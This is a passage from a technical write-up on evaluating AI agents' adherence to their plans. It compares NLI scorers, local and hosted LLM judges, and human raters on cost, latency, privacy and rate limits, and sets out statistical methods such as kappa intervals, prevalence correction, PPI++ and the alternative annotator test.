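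*PlaylistEval* provides a rough measure of speed. Gemma-4-26B took 3.9 hours and cost $15.50 to score the 630 pairs on an H200, which has more memory than the H100. If it processed about as many tokens as the hosted judges did, it ran at 6 to 17 million tokens per hour. At that speed, the 10,000 traces would take 12 to 34 hours and cost about $47 to $136 at the benchmark's rate of $4 per hour. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two because video and text place different demands on a model.

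A local decision model saves time because it doesn't write out an assessment. Weng and colleagues replaced their hosted judge with a local 4-billion-parameter decision model, which sorted 1,000 sessions in about three minutes on one GPU, at a cost of about $0.06. It agreed with the hosted judge on 91 percent of test sessions about whether each belonged to the company's own field of engineering, but it was much worse at choosing among eight topics. It also read only the short summaries, so the low cost doesn't apply to full traces.

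*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) tested six judges on 462 ALFWorld runs. In two paired comparisons, decision models cost 28 and 43 percent less per score than ordinary prompted LLMs. They also missed fewer of the actions that advanced the task and fewer of those that achieved nothing, though one decision model still missed 57 percent of the second kind.

Small classifiers can sometimes replace a local LLM. In *DecomposeRL* (2026), a model was trained to check claims, using feedback from a 32-billion-parameter judge. Replacing that judge with eight classifiers of 400 million parameters each cut the training run from 240 to 48 GPU-hours. Accuracy fell by half a point on familiar data and about one point on new data. Training the classifiers took another 24 GPU-hours, so even the first run needed only 72 in total.

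### Human labels and the whole budget

Testing any of the three scorers requires human labels. If two people each label 500 traces and spend ten minutes on each, the labelling takes about 167 hours. At an assumed $30 per hour, that costs $5,000, or 11 times as much as a pass with Sonnet.

A rater could plausibly label a short ALFWorld trace in ten minutes, but not one of 20,000 tokens. A trace that long is roughly equivalent to 15,000 words of ordinary prose, which takes an hour to read at 250 words per minute. Without a tool that takes raters to the relevant records, the labelling could take 1,000 hours.

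| Item | Time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3-base, RTX 4090 | 6.9 hours | $19 |
| DeBERTaV3-large, RTX 4090 | 19.8 hours | $53 |
| Small DeBERTa, laptop | ten days or more | electricity |
| Gemma-4-26B, H200 | 12–34 hours | $47–136 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | depends on rate limits | $22.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | depends on rate limits | $450 |
| Human labels for 500 traces | 167–1,000 hours | $5,000–30,000 |

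The DeBERTa costs assume $2.69 per GPU-hour, the price in *RoboJev* for an H100. An RTX 4090 should be cheaper to rent.

An NLI model is therefore not always cheaper than a hosted judge. In the MiniCheck tests of 2024, GPT-4 cost more than 400 times as much as the small model, but here Haiku 5.5 costs about the same as DeBERTaV3-base. Hosted models have become much cheaper, and an NLI model has to reread each window for every plan unit. With six units and overlapping windows, it processes about seven times as many tokens as an LLM that reads each trace once. These prices don't measure how well Haiku 5.5 judges plan adherence.

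Cost estimates based on rental prices also assume that the GPU is always busy. *RoboJev*'s estimate leaves out queues, spare capacity and the time needed to obtain a GPU. Keeping an H100 available for a 30-day month at $2.69 per hour costs about $1,900, even if no traces arrive.

### Scoring while the agent runs

A delay of a few seconds hardly matters when scoring finished traces, but it matters if the agent has to wait for a verdict after every action. An NLI model only has to compare the new record with the plan units, which for six units takes about 44 milliseconds on the RTX 4090 and 1.5 seconds on the laptop.

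LLM judges are usually slower. The calls in *MCAIR* took one to three seconds on average. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis measured Sonnet 5.5 at 139 tokens per second. At that speed, 500 tokens take 3.6 seconds to generate, and another 4,000 reasoning tokens bring the total to 32 seconds. If the agent takes 20 actions and waits for the judge each time, the judge adds between 72 seconds and 11 minutes.

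The cost also rises, because the judge needs the history to interpret each new action. If each of the 20 actions adds 1,000 tokens, the judge reads 1,000 tokens after the first action, 2,000 after the second, and 210,000 in total. On Sonnet, this costs $0.42 per run, compared with $0.04 for reading the finished trace once. Caching reduces the $0.42 to about $0.07.

Running the judge alongside the agent can reduce the delay. *SeekJudge* (2026), which scores computer-use agents during training, cut the overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round by starting to judge before the run ended. This works for training and monitoring, but not when the verdict is needed in time to block the agent's next action.

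A local judge avoids the network but still needs hardware. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) added a 117-billion-parameter judge on its own H100 to a training run. The run took 11.7 hours instead of 8.8 and used five GPUs instead of four, so the GPU-hours rose by two thirds.

### Data that leaves the site

A trace contains everything the agent read, which may include material its owner would not knowingly send to another company. Weng and colleagues report that their coding sessions included source code, internal hostnames and references to private conversations. They decided against a hosted judge partly because automatic redaction can miss such details, which would then be sent with the trace.

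Evaluation software installed locally can still send traces to outside servers. DeepEval runs on the developer's machine, but its plan adherence metric uses OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.4 by default. Developers can replace that model with their own LLM, including a local one. In the mode that uses only Jev, the metric sends TypeSafe the name, type, inputs, outputs and tool calls of each logged operation.

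Anthropic and OpenAI charge 10 percent more to process eligible requests in a chosen region, which would raise the Sonnet bill from $450 to $495. Choosing a region does not limit how long the provider keeps a copy of the trace, so the evaluator should check the contract for the retention period, any exceptions for abuse investigations, whether staff may read requests, and whether the provider may train on them. The evaluator should also check the terms of any discount. In its price list, for example, OpenAI halves the token prices of a fine-tuned o4-mini for customers who share their data.

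### Rate limits and outages

Providers limit how much each customer can send per minute. Anthropic has Start, Build and Scale tiers, with higher limits for larger customers. The minimum time for a pass is:

minutes = total input tokens / input tokens allowed per minute

At an assumed limit of one million tokens per minute, processing the 200 million tokens takes at least 200 minutes, and three repeats take at least ten hours.

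Batch services can be fast enough for finished traces. *AgentHER* (2026), a system that finds new uses for failed agent runs, processed 3,000 of them through OpenAI's batch service in 16 to 26 minutes. This cost $1.78 to $2.98, much less than the worked example, so the timing doesn't show how long that example's 10,000 traces of 20,000 tokens would take.

During an outage, a program that scores finished traces can save its place and continue later. For live scoring, the evaluator has to decide beforehand whether the agent should wait or carry on without a verdict. Automatically switching to another judge can distort the results unnoticed. In DeepEval's hybrid mode, for example, an LLM makes the decision if a call to Jev fails, so a short outage could leave one report with scores from two judges. The evaluator should rescore the traces that the LLM judged in Jev's place.

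### Isolated machines

Some organizations run agents on machines with no internet connection to protect data or to contain the agent. A local scorer can work there, but someone first has to download its weights on a connected machine and transfer them. DeBERTa-v3-large, with 435 million parameters, takes up about 1.7 GB at 32 bits per parameter, and Gemma-4-26B takes up about 52 GB at 16 bits. The transfer must also include the tokenizer, configuration files and software packages, because a missing file may go unnoticed until the program tries to fetch it.

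The evaluator should download a specific revision of the model rather than the repository's current version. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) used five local judges without recording their revisions and acknowledges that exact reproduction can't be guaranteed.

To check that the weights arrived intact, the evaluator computes a checksum, a short code derived from a file's contents, on the isolated machine and compares it with the publisher's. A match doesn't show that the publisher's file is safe. Some older weight formats can run code when loaded, so a format that stores only numbers is preferable. The evaluator then scores a few pairs with known answers to confirm that the model works without a connection.

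Whether an isolated agent needs a local judge depends on why it is isolated. If the purpose is to contain the agent, the evaluator can export the finished trace and send it to a hosted judge from another machine, without giving the agent network access or the judge access to the agent's environment. If the purpose is to keep the data private, the trace can't be sent to an outside provider, so the scorer has to run locally.

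## What a study needs in order to establish agreement

A few hundred well-chosen traces would be enough to compare an NLI model, a local LLM judge and a hosted LLM judge with human raters. The main result would be each scorer's accuracy on single plan units, meaning the share of units it labels the same way as the human raters.

### Four scorers and one list of plan units

The study compares four scorers:

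- an NLI model fine-tuned on action records
- a local LLM judge, such as Gemma-4-26B
- a hosted LLM judge
- a simple rule that credits a unit if the trace contains a successful action with the same verb and object

Including a local LLM judge lets the study separate the effect of a scorer's type from the effect of where it runs. The rule-based scorer shows how much accuracy the other three scorers add over plain matching.

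All four scorers receive the same plan units and the same records of commands and replies. One program extracts the units, and a person corrects the list before scoring. If the agent revised its plan, the list also records when each revision took effect. As a side experiment, the judges can also score the raw traces, which would show how much reading the whole run helps them.

The evaluator sets the NLI model's threshold and the judges' prompts on traces from other tasks, then keeps them fixed. Trying several prompts on the test traces and reporting the best one inflates the result. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs could stand in for human annotators on 20 datasets. The LLMs passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt and in 95 when each used its best of up to five prompting techniques, though some of the extra passes are probably due to chance.

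### Choosing the traces

Suppose the study uses three agents in three environments: ALFWorld, websites and code repositories. It classifies each plan as short (up to four units), medium (five to seven) or long (eight or more), and each run as solved or unsolved. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2, or 54 combinations. Five traces from each combination give 270 traces, with about 1,620 plan units if plans average six units.

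An even sample like this contains enough long plans and failures to study, but it doesn't resemble ordinary use. If a scorer is 95 percent accurate on short plans, 90 percent on medium ones and 70 percent on long ones, its accuracy in the sample is 85 percent. If half of the plan units in ordinary use come from short plans, 40 percent from medium ones and 10 percent from long ones, its accuracy in ordinary use is 90.5 percent. The evaluator should report both figures.

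Some tasks should force the agent to change its plan. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, includes tasks in which the user changes the goal partway through the conversation. It also labels success by comparing the final state of the environment with the expected one, so the label doesn't depend on a judge.

The study should use new traces. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) warn in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that an LLM's training data may include public datasets. A judge could then reproduce the published labels from memory instead of assessing the traces.

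### What the raters see and record

Three people label every trace independently. Two would be enough to calculate kappa, but the tests of whether a model can replace a human rater require three. At ten minutes to an hour per reading, the 810 readings take between 135 and 810 hours.

The raters see the goal, the plan units, the agent's commands and the environment's replies, just as the scorers do. If they also saw screenshots that the NLI model can't read, the model's errors would partly reflect missing information. The raters don't see the agent's name, its final report, whether it solved the task or what any scorer decided. A rater who knows that the task succeeded may credit steps that the agent skipped.

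For each unit, the rater chooses "carried out", "not carried out" or "ambiguous", and explains any "ambiguous" rating. For the whole trace, the rater gives an adherence grade from 0 to 3 and says whether the agent kept to the declared order. The same people therefore answer both the concrete question about each unit and the broad question about the whole plan. On the broad question, the raters in Oota and colleagues reached a kappa of only 0.35. If raters agree well about units but poorly about whole plans, the broad question is causing the disagreement.

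The reference label for a unit is the one that at least two of the three raters chose. If all three chose differently, the unit counts as ambiguous. The evaluator also keeps the individual labels, because the majority label doesn't show how often the raters disagreed.

### Units with two defensible labels

Suppose the plan includes "run the tests" and the agent runs half of them. One careful rater could mark the unit as carried out and another could mark it as not carried out. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that making raters pick a single answer in such cases loses information. They compare this "forced choice" with a "response set", in which the rater selects every reasonable answer. For a yes-or-no question, adding a "maybe" option records the same information.

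Forcing raters to choose a label for ambiguous units can result in the wrong scorer being ranked first. In this invented example, 70 of 100 units are clear and 30 are ambiguous. When the raters have to choose, they label 24 of the ambiguous units "carried out" and six "not carried out".

| | Scorer P | Scorer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Clear units labelled correctly | 70 of 70 | 60 of 70 |
| Label given to all ambiguous units | not carried out | carried out |
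| Agreement with forced choices | 76% | 84% |
| Share of labels that are defensible | 100% | 90% |

Scorer Q made all ten of the real mistakes, and it wins under forced choice only because it breaks ties the way the raters do. In an experiment with five commercial LLMs that rated toxic comments, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual validation methods chose a judge that performed 34 percent worse than the one their own approach chose.

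Their model assumes that all raters make careless errors at the same rate and resolve ambiguous cases in the same way. This is doubtful if one rater is strict and another lenient. The "ambiguous" label also becomes useless if raters apply it to everything difficult. If 60 of 100 units are ambiguous and either answer counts as correct on them, a scorer that guesses at random will be about 80 percent accurate. The study should therefore report the share of ambiguous units and calculate its main accuracy figure on the rest.

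### Kappa and the balance of labels

Two pairs of raters can agree equally often and have very different kappas. In both columns of this table, the raters agree on 90 of 100 units:

| | Labels split evenly | Both raters say "carried out" 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "carried out" | 45 | 85 |
| Both say "not carried out" | 45 | 5 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
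| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the second column, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

The lower value reflects a real weakness, though people sometimes dismiss it as a quirk of the formula. If the disagreements split evenly, each rater in the second column marks ten units as not carried out, and the other rater agrees on only five of them. In the first column, the other rater agrees on 45 of 50. The first pair is therefore much more reliable than the second for finding skipped steps.

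Kappa therefore depends on how the evaluator selects the traces. A study that samples solved and unsolved runs equally will probably include more skipped steps than ordinary use does, and so get a higher kappa from the same raters. The full table of counts lets readers recalculate agreement for a different mix.

### How many traces the study needs

A kappa from 100 traces is very imprecise. An approximate 95 percent interval, which treats chance agreement as known, is:

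kappa ± 1.96 × √[observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / n] / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 68 of 100 traces and chance agreement is 0.50, kappa is 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.18 to 0.54. That interval covers everything from very poor agreement to what many researchers would call moderate agreement. For the kappa of 0.35 in Oota and colleagues, the same formula gives an interval from roughly 0.15 to 0.55. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many traces.

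Comparing two scorers takes more items still. Because both score the same units, only units on which one is right and the other is wrong can separate them. Let d be the share of such units and δ the difference in accuracy. To detect the difference with 80 percent probability in a paired test at the 5 percent significance level, the study needs:

n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²)]² / δ²

Suppose only the first scorer is right on 10 percent of units and only the second is right on 5 percent. Then exactly one scorer is right on 15 percent of units (d = 0.15), their accuracies differ by 5 percentage points (δ = 0.05), and the study needs about 469 independent units. If each scorer were tested on a separate set of units, detecting a difference between 80 and 85 percent accuracy would take about 906 units per scorer, or 1,812 in total.

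The 469 units must be independent, and units from one trace aren't. If a scorer misunderstands how a website reports errors, it may get four units wrong in the same run. With m units per trace and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective number of units is:

effective units = total units / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For plans with six units, the number of traces needed varies widely:

| Correlation between units of one trace | Traces needed |
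|---|---|
| 0 | 79 |
| 0.3 | 196 |
| 1 | 469 |

The correlation is unknown, but a pilot with 30 traces would give a rough estimate. At a correlation of 0.3, the 1,620 units in the proposed study are equivalent to 648 independent ones. That is enough for two planned comparisons, NLI model against local judge and local judge against hosted judge. Testing each at the 2.5 percent level, to allow for two chances of a false positive, raises the requirement from 469 independent units to 568.

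Several agents may also attempt the same task, so their traces can share the same difficulties. The simplest way to handle both kinds of dependence is to calculate intervals by resampling whole tasks, with all their traces and units.

### Correcting a measured adherence rate

Once the study has measured a scorer's errors, an evaluator can use them to correct later results. Suppose a scorer marks 40 percent of 10,000 plan units as carried out. The human labels show that it credits 90 percent of completed units (its sensitivity) and rejects 80 percent of uncompleted ones (its specificity). The corrected rate is:

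true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.40 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.70, or 28.6 percent. As a check, if the agent completed 28.6 percent of the units, the scorer would correctly credit 25.7 percent of all units and wrongly credit another 14.3 percent, for a total of 40 percent.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and gives an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. Suppose people labelled 300 of the units, chosen at random, and found 86 completed and 214 not. Without the paper's small-sample adjustments, the corrected rate is 28.6 percent plus or minus 6.2 points. An interval that ignored the scorer's errors would run from 39 to 41 percent, which is narrower but too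 high.

**When the correction is worth using.** The 300 human labels alone would estimate the rate to within 5.1 points, so the correction made the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues work out when correction is better than using the labels directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85 percent, and even that is enough only when the true rate is near one half. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

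The correction is more attractive if the evaluator can measure a scorer's errors once and reuse them for many agents, but the errors may differ between agents. Suppose the scorer's specificity is 0.80 for agent X and 0.70 for agent Y, whose failed actions look more like successes. X completes 50 percent of its units and Y completes 47 percent. The scorer reports 55 percent for X and about 58 percent for Y. Correcting both with X's error rates gives 50 percent for X and 55 percent for Y, so the worse agent ranks higher.

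Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. He summarizes a judge's quality as J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 0 for a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Because the correction divides by J, a small J magnifies errors in the observed rate. At a J of 0.2, an error of one point becomes five. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing error rates between them.

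**Errors in the human labels.** Lee and colleagues treat the human label as the truth and assume that raters have resolved any disagreement. If the raters are often wrong, the correction can make an accurate rate less accurate. Suppose a perfect scorer reports the true rate of 28.6 percent, but the human labels are wrong on a random 10 percent of units. Measured against those labels, the scorer's sensitivity is 0.78 and its specificity is 0.96. The correction then changes 28.6 percent to 32.9 percent, the rate the raters would have reported.

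### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a small set of human labels with a large set of automatic scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). It starts from the human labels and uses the scorer only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (scorer's rate on all units − scorer's rate in sample)

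Suppose the raters mark 30 percent of the 300 sampled units as carried out. The scorer marks 41 percent of the same units and 40 percent of all 10,000. The sample appears to contain a slightly higher share of carried-out units than the full set, so with λ set to 1, the estimate falls to 0.30 + (0.40 − 0.41), or 29 percent. The scorer marks too many units as carried out, but this bias cancels out because it affects both of the scorer's rates.

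A later version, PPI++, chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. A poor scorer gets a λ near 0, which leaves the human labels almost unchanged. For the scorer in this example, λ is about 0.6. The three methods then compare as follows:

| Method, using the same 300 human labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.1 points |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | ±6.2 points |
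| PPI++ | ±3.9 points |

A study using only human labels would need about 510 labelled units to match the precision of PPI++ with 300. All three margins assume that the units are independent. If the 300 units came from 50 traces, with a correlation of 0.3 between units from the same trace, each margin would be about 1.6 times as wide.

The gain depends on how closely the scorer's labels correlate with human labels. If r is that correlation and the evaluator has many automatic scores, PPI++ multiplies the margin by √(1 − r²). In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences on 68 percent of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. For a yes-or-no question with evenly split labels and errors, that agreement rate would give a correlation of about 0.37 and shrink the margin by only 7 percent.

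PPI also requires the labelled units to represent the rest. Suppose the evaluator reuses labels from an easier set of tasks, where the agent completed half the units and the scorer marks 55 percent as completed. With λ at 1, the estimate would be 0.50 + (0.40 − 0.55), or 35 percent instead of 28.6 percent. Lee and colleagues show that the older correction avoids this error as long as the scorer's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets of tasks. PPI++ is therefore the better choice when the evaluator can label a random sample of the actual traces, but the correction may do better when only older labels are available.

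Choosing which units to label as the work goes on, for example by sending raters the ones on which the scorers disagree, can cause a similar problem. Most versions of PPI assume that the choice doesn't depend on earlier results. Like the correction, PPI also reproduces any consistent mistake in the human labels.

### Testing whether a scorer can replace a rater

A scorer that agrees with the majority label on 85 percent of units may be better or worse than a typical human rater. The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues makes that comparison directly. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items:

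1. Set aside one rater's labels.
2. For each unit, check whether the scorer or that rater agrees with more of the remaining raters. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the scorer does as well as the rater, allowing it a small handicap, ε, because it is cheaper.
4. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests.
5. Accept the scorer if it passes against at least half of the raters.

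Suppose that, on 100 units, the scorer matches the other raters better on 8, the rater matches them better on 12, and they tie on 80. The scorer is then at least as good on 88 percent of units, and the rater on 92 percent. Calderon and colleagues use a handicap of 0.2 when the raters are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The scorer passes with a handicap of 0.2 (p is about 0.0003) but fails with 0.1 (p is about 0.09). Because the handicap can change the result, the evaluator must fix it before seeing the results.

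The test was designed for LLMs, but it uses only labels, so it works equally well for an NLI model or a rule. It assumes independent items, so the study should draw one plan unit at random from each of the 270 traces.

Poor agreement between raters can distort the result in either direction. If the remaining raters contradict each other, the comparison becomes noisy and even a good scorer may fail. If the rater set aside is careless, a mediocre scorer may beat that rater. Calderon and colleagues advise reporting how well the raters agree and, if agreement is poor, using more items and a handicap below 0.1.

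In the original test, the same raters must label every item. Omar and colleagues' newer version removes this requirement, which helps if ten people share the work. It still needs at least three labels per unit. A program repeatedly draws three human labels for each unit, replaces one with the scorer's, and compares agreement before and after. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha. The scorer passes if the data show that any loss is smaller than:

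allowed loss = 0.1 × (1 − agreement between the human raters)

If agreement among the human raters is 0.35, agreement may fall by at most 0.065. In simulations with four labels, this test accepted 88 percent of the scorers that were better than the humans when it used 100 items, and 98 percent when it used 200. Tasks with only two labels need more items.

The test allows a larger loss when the raters agree less, and when agreement is low enough, even random labels pass. In a group of three, two of the three pairs include the scorer, so replacing its labels with random ones cuts agreement to roughly a third. If the humans' agreement is 0.35, the loss is about 0.23, far above the limit of 0.065. If their agreement is only 0.05, the loss is about 0.03, which is within the limit of 0.095. Omar and colleagues found that random labels began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, and they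 recommend using the test only when it is at least 0.2. The kappa in Oota and colleagues is above 0.2, but the lower end of its interval is not.

Neither test can detect a mistake that the scorer and the people both make. If the agent failed to pick up the pillow and they all miss this, the shared mistake counts as agreement and raises the scorer's result.

### Results that would favour each scorer

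The evaluator should decide before the study how large a difference between scorers matters. Five percentage points of accuracy is a reasonable threshold for comparing agents, but not for detecting dangerous actions. With 648 effective units, if one scorer is right and the other wrong on 15 percent of them, the 95 percent interval for the difference in accuracy is about plus or minus three points.

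A cheaper scorer is good enough if the whole interval for its accuracy minus the hosted judge's lies above −5 points. An NLI model that is one point less accurate than the judge, with an interval from −4 to +2, meets this standard. One that is three points less accurate, with an interval from −6 to 0, does not, even though the difference isn't statistically significant.

| Result | What it favours |
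|---|---|
| The rule is good enough compared with the most accurate scorer | the rule, in environments with similar commands and replies |
| The NLI model clearly beats the rule and is good enough compared with both judges | the NLI model |
| The local judge clearly beats the NLI model and is good enough compared with the hosted judge | the local judge |
| The hosted judge clearly beats the local judge | the hosted judge, if the traces may leave the site |
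| No scorer passes the alternative annotator test | human raters, with PPI++ to make their labels go further |
| The raters agree poorly about single units | no scorer until the evaluator has rewritten the units or the rubric |

The second and third rows require more than overall accuracy. The cheaper scorer must also catch nearly as many skipped units as the more expensive one, and its rate of false credit must not rise as traces get longer. A rising rate is the main risk with an NLI model that reads traces in windows.

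The results may well differ between environments. The rule could do best in ALFWorld, where every reply follows a template, and fail on websites, where the same action can appear in many forms. With 90 traces per environment, the study could detect a difference of about ten points in each one, but not five. If the result in one environment is close, the study would need more traces from that environment, using new tasks and the same thresholds and prompts.
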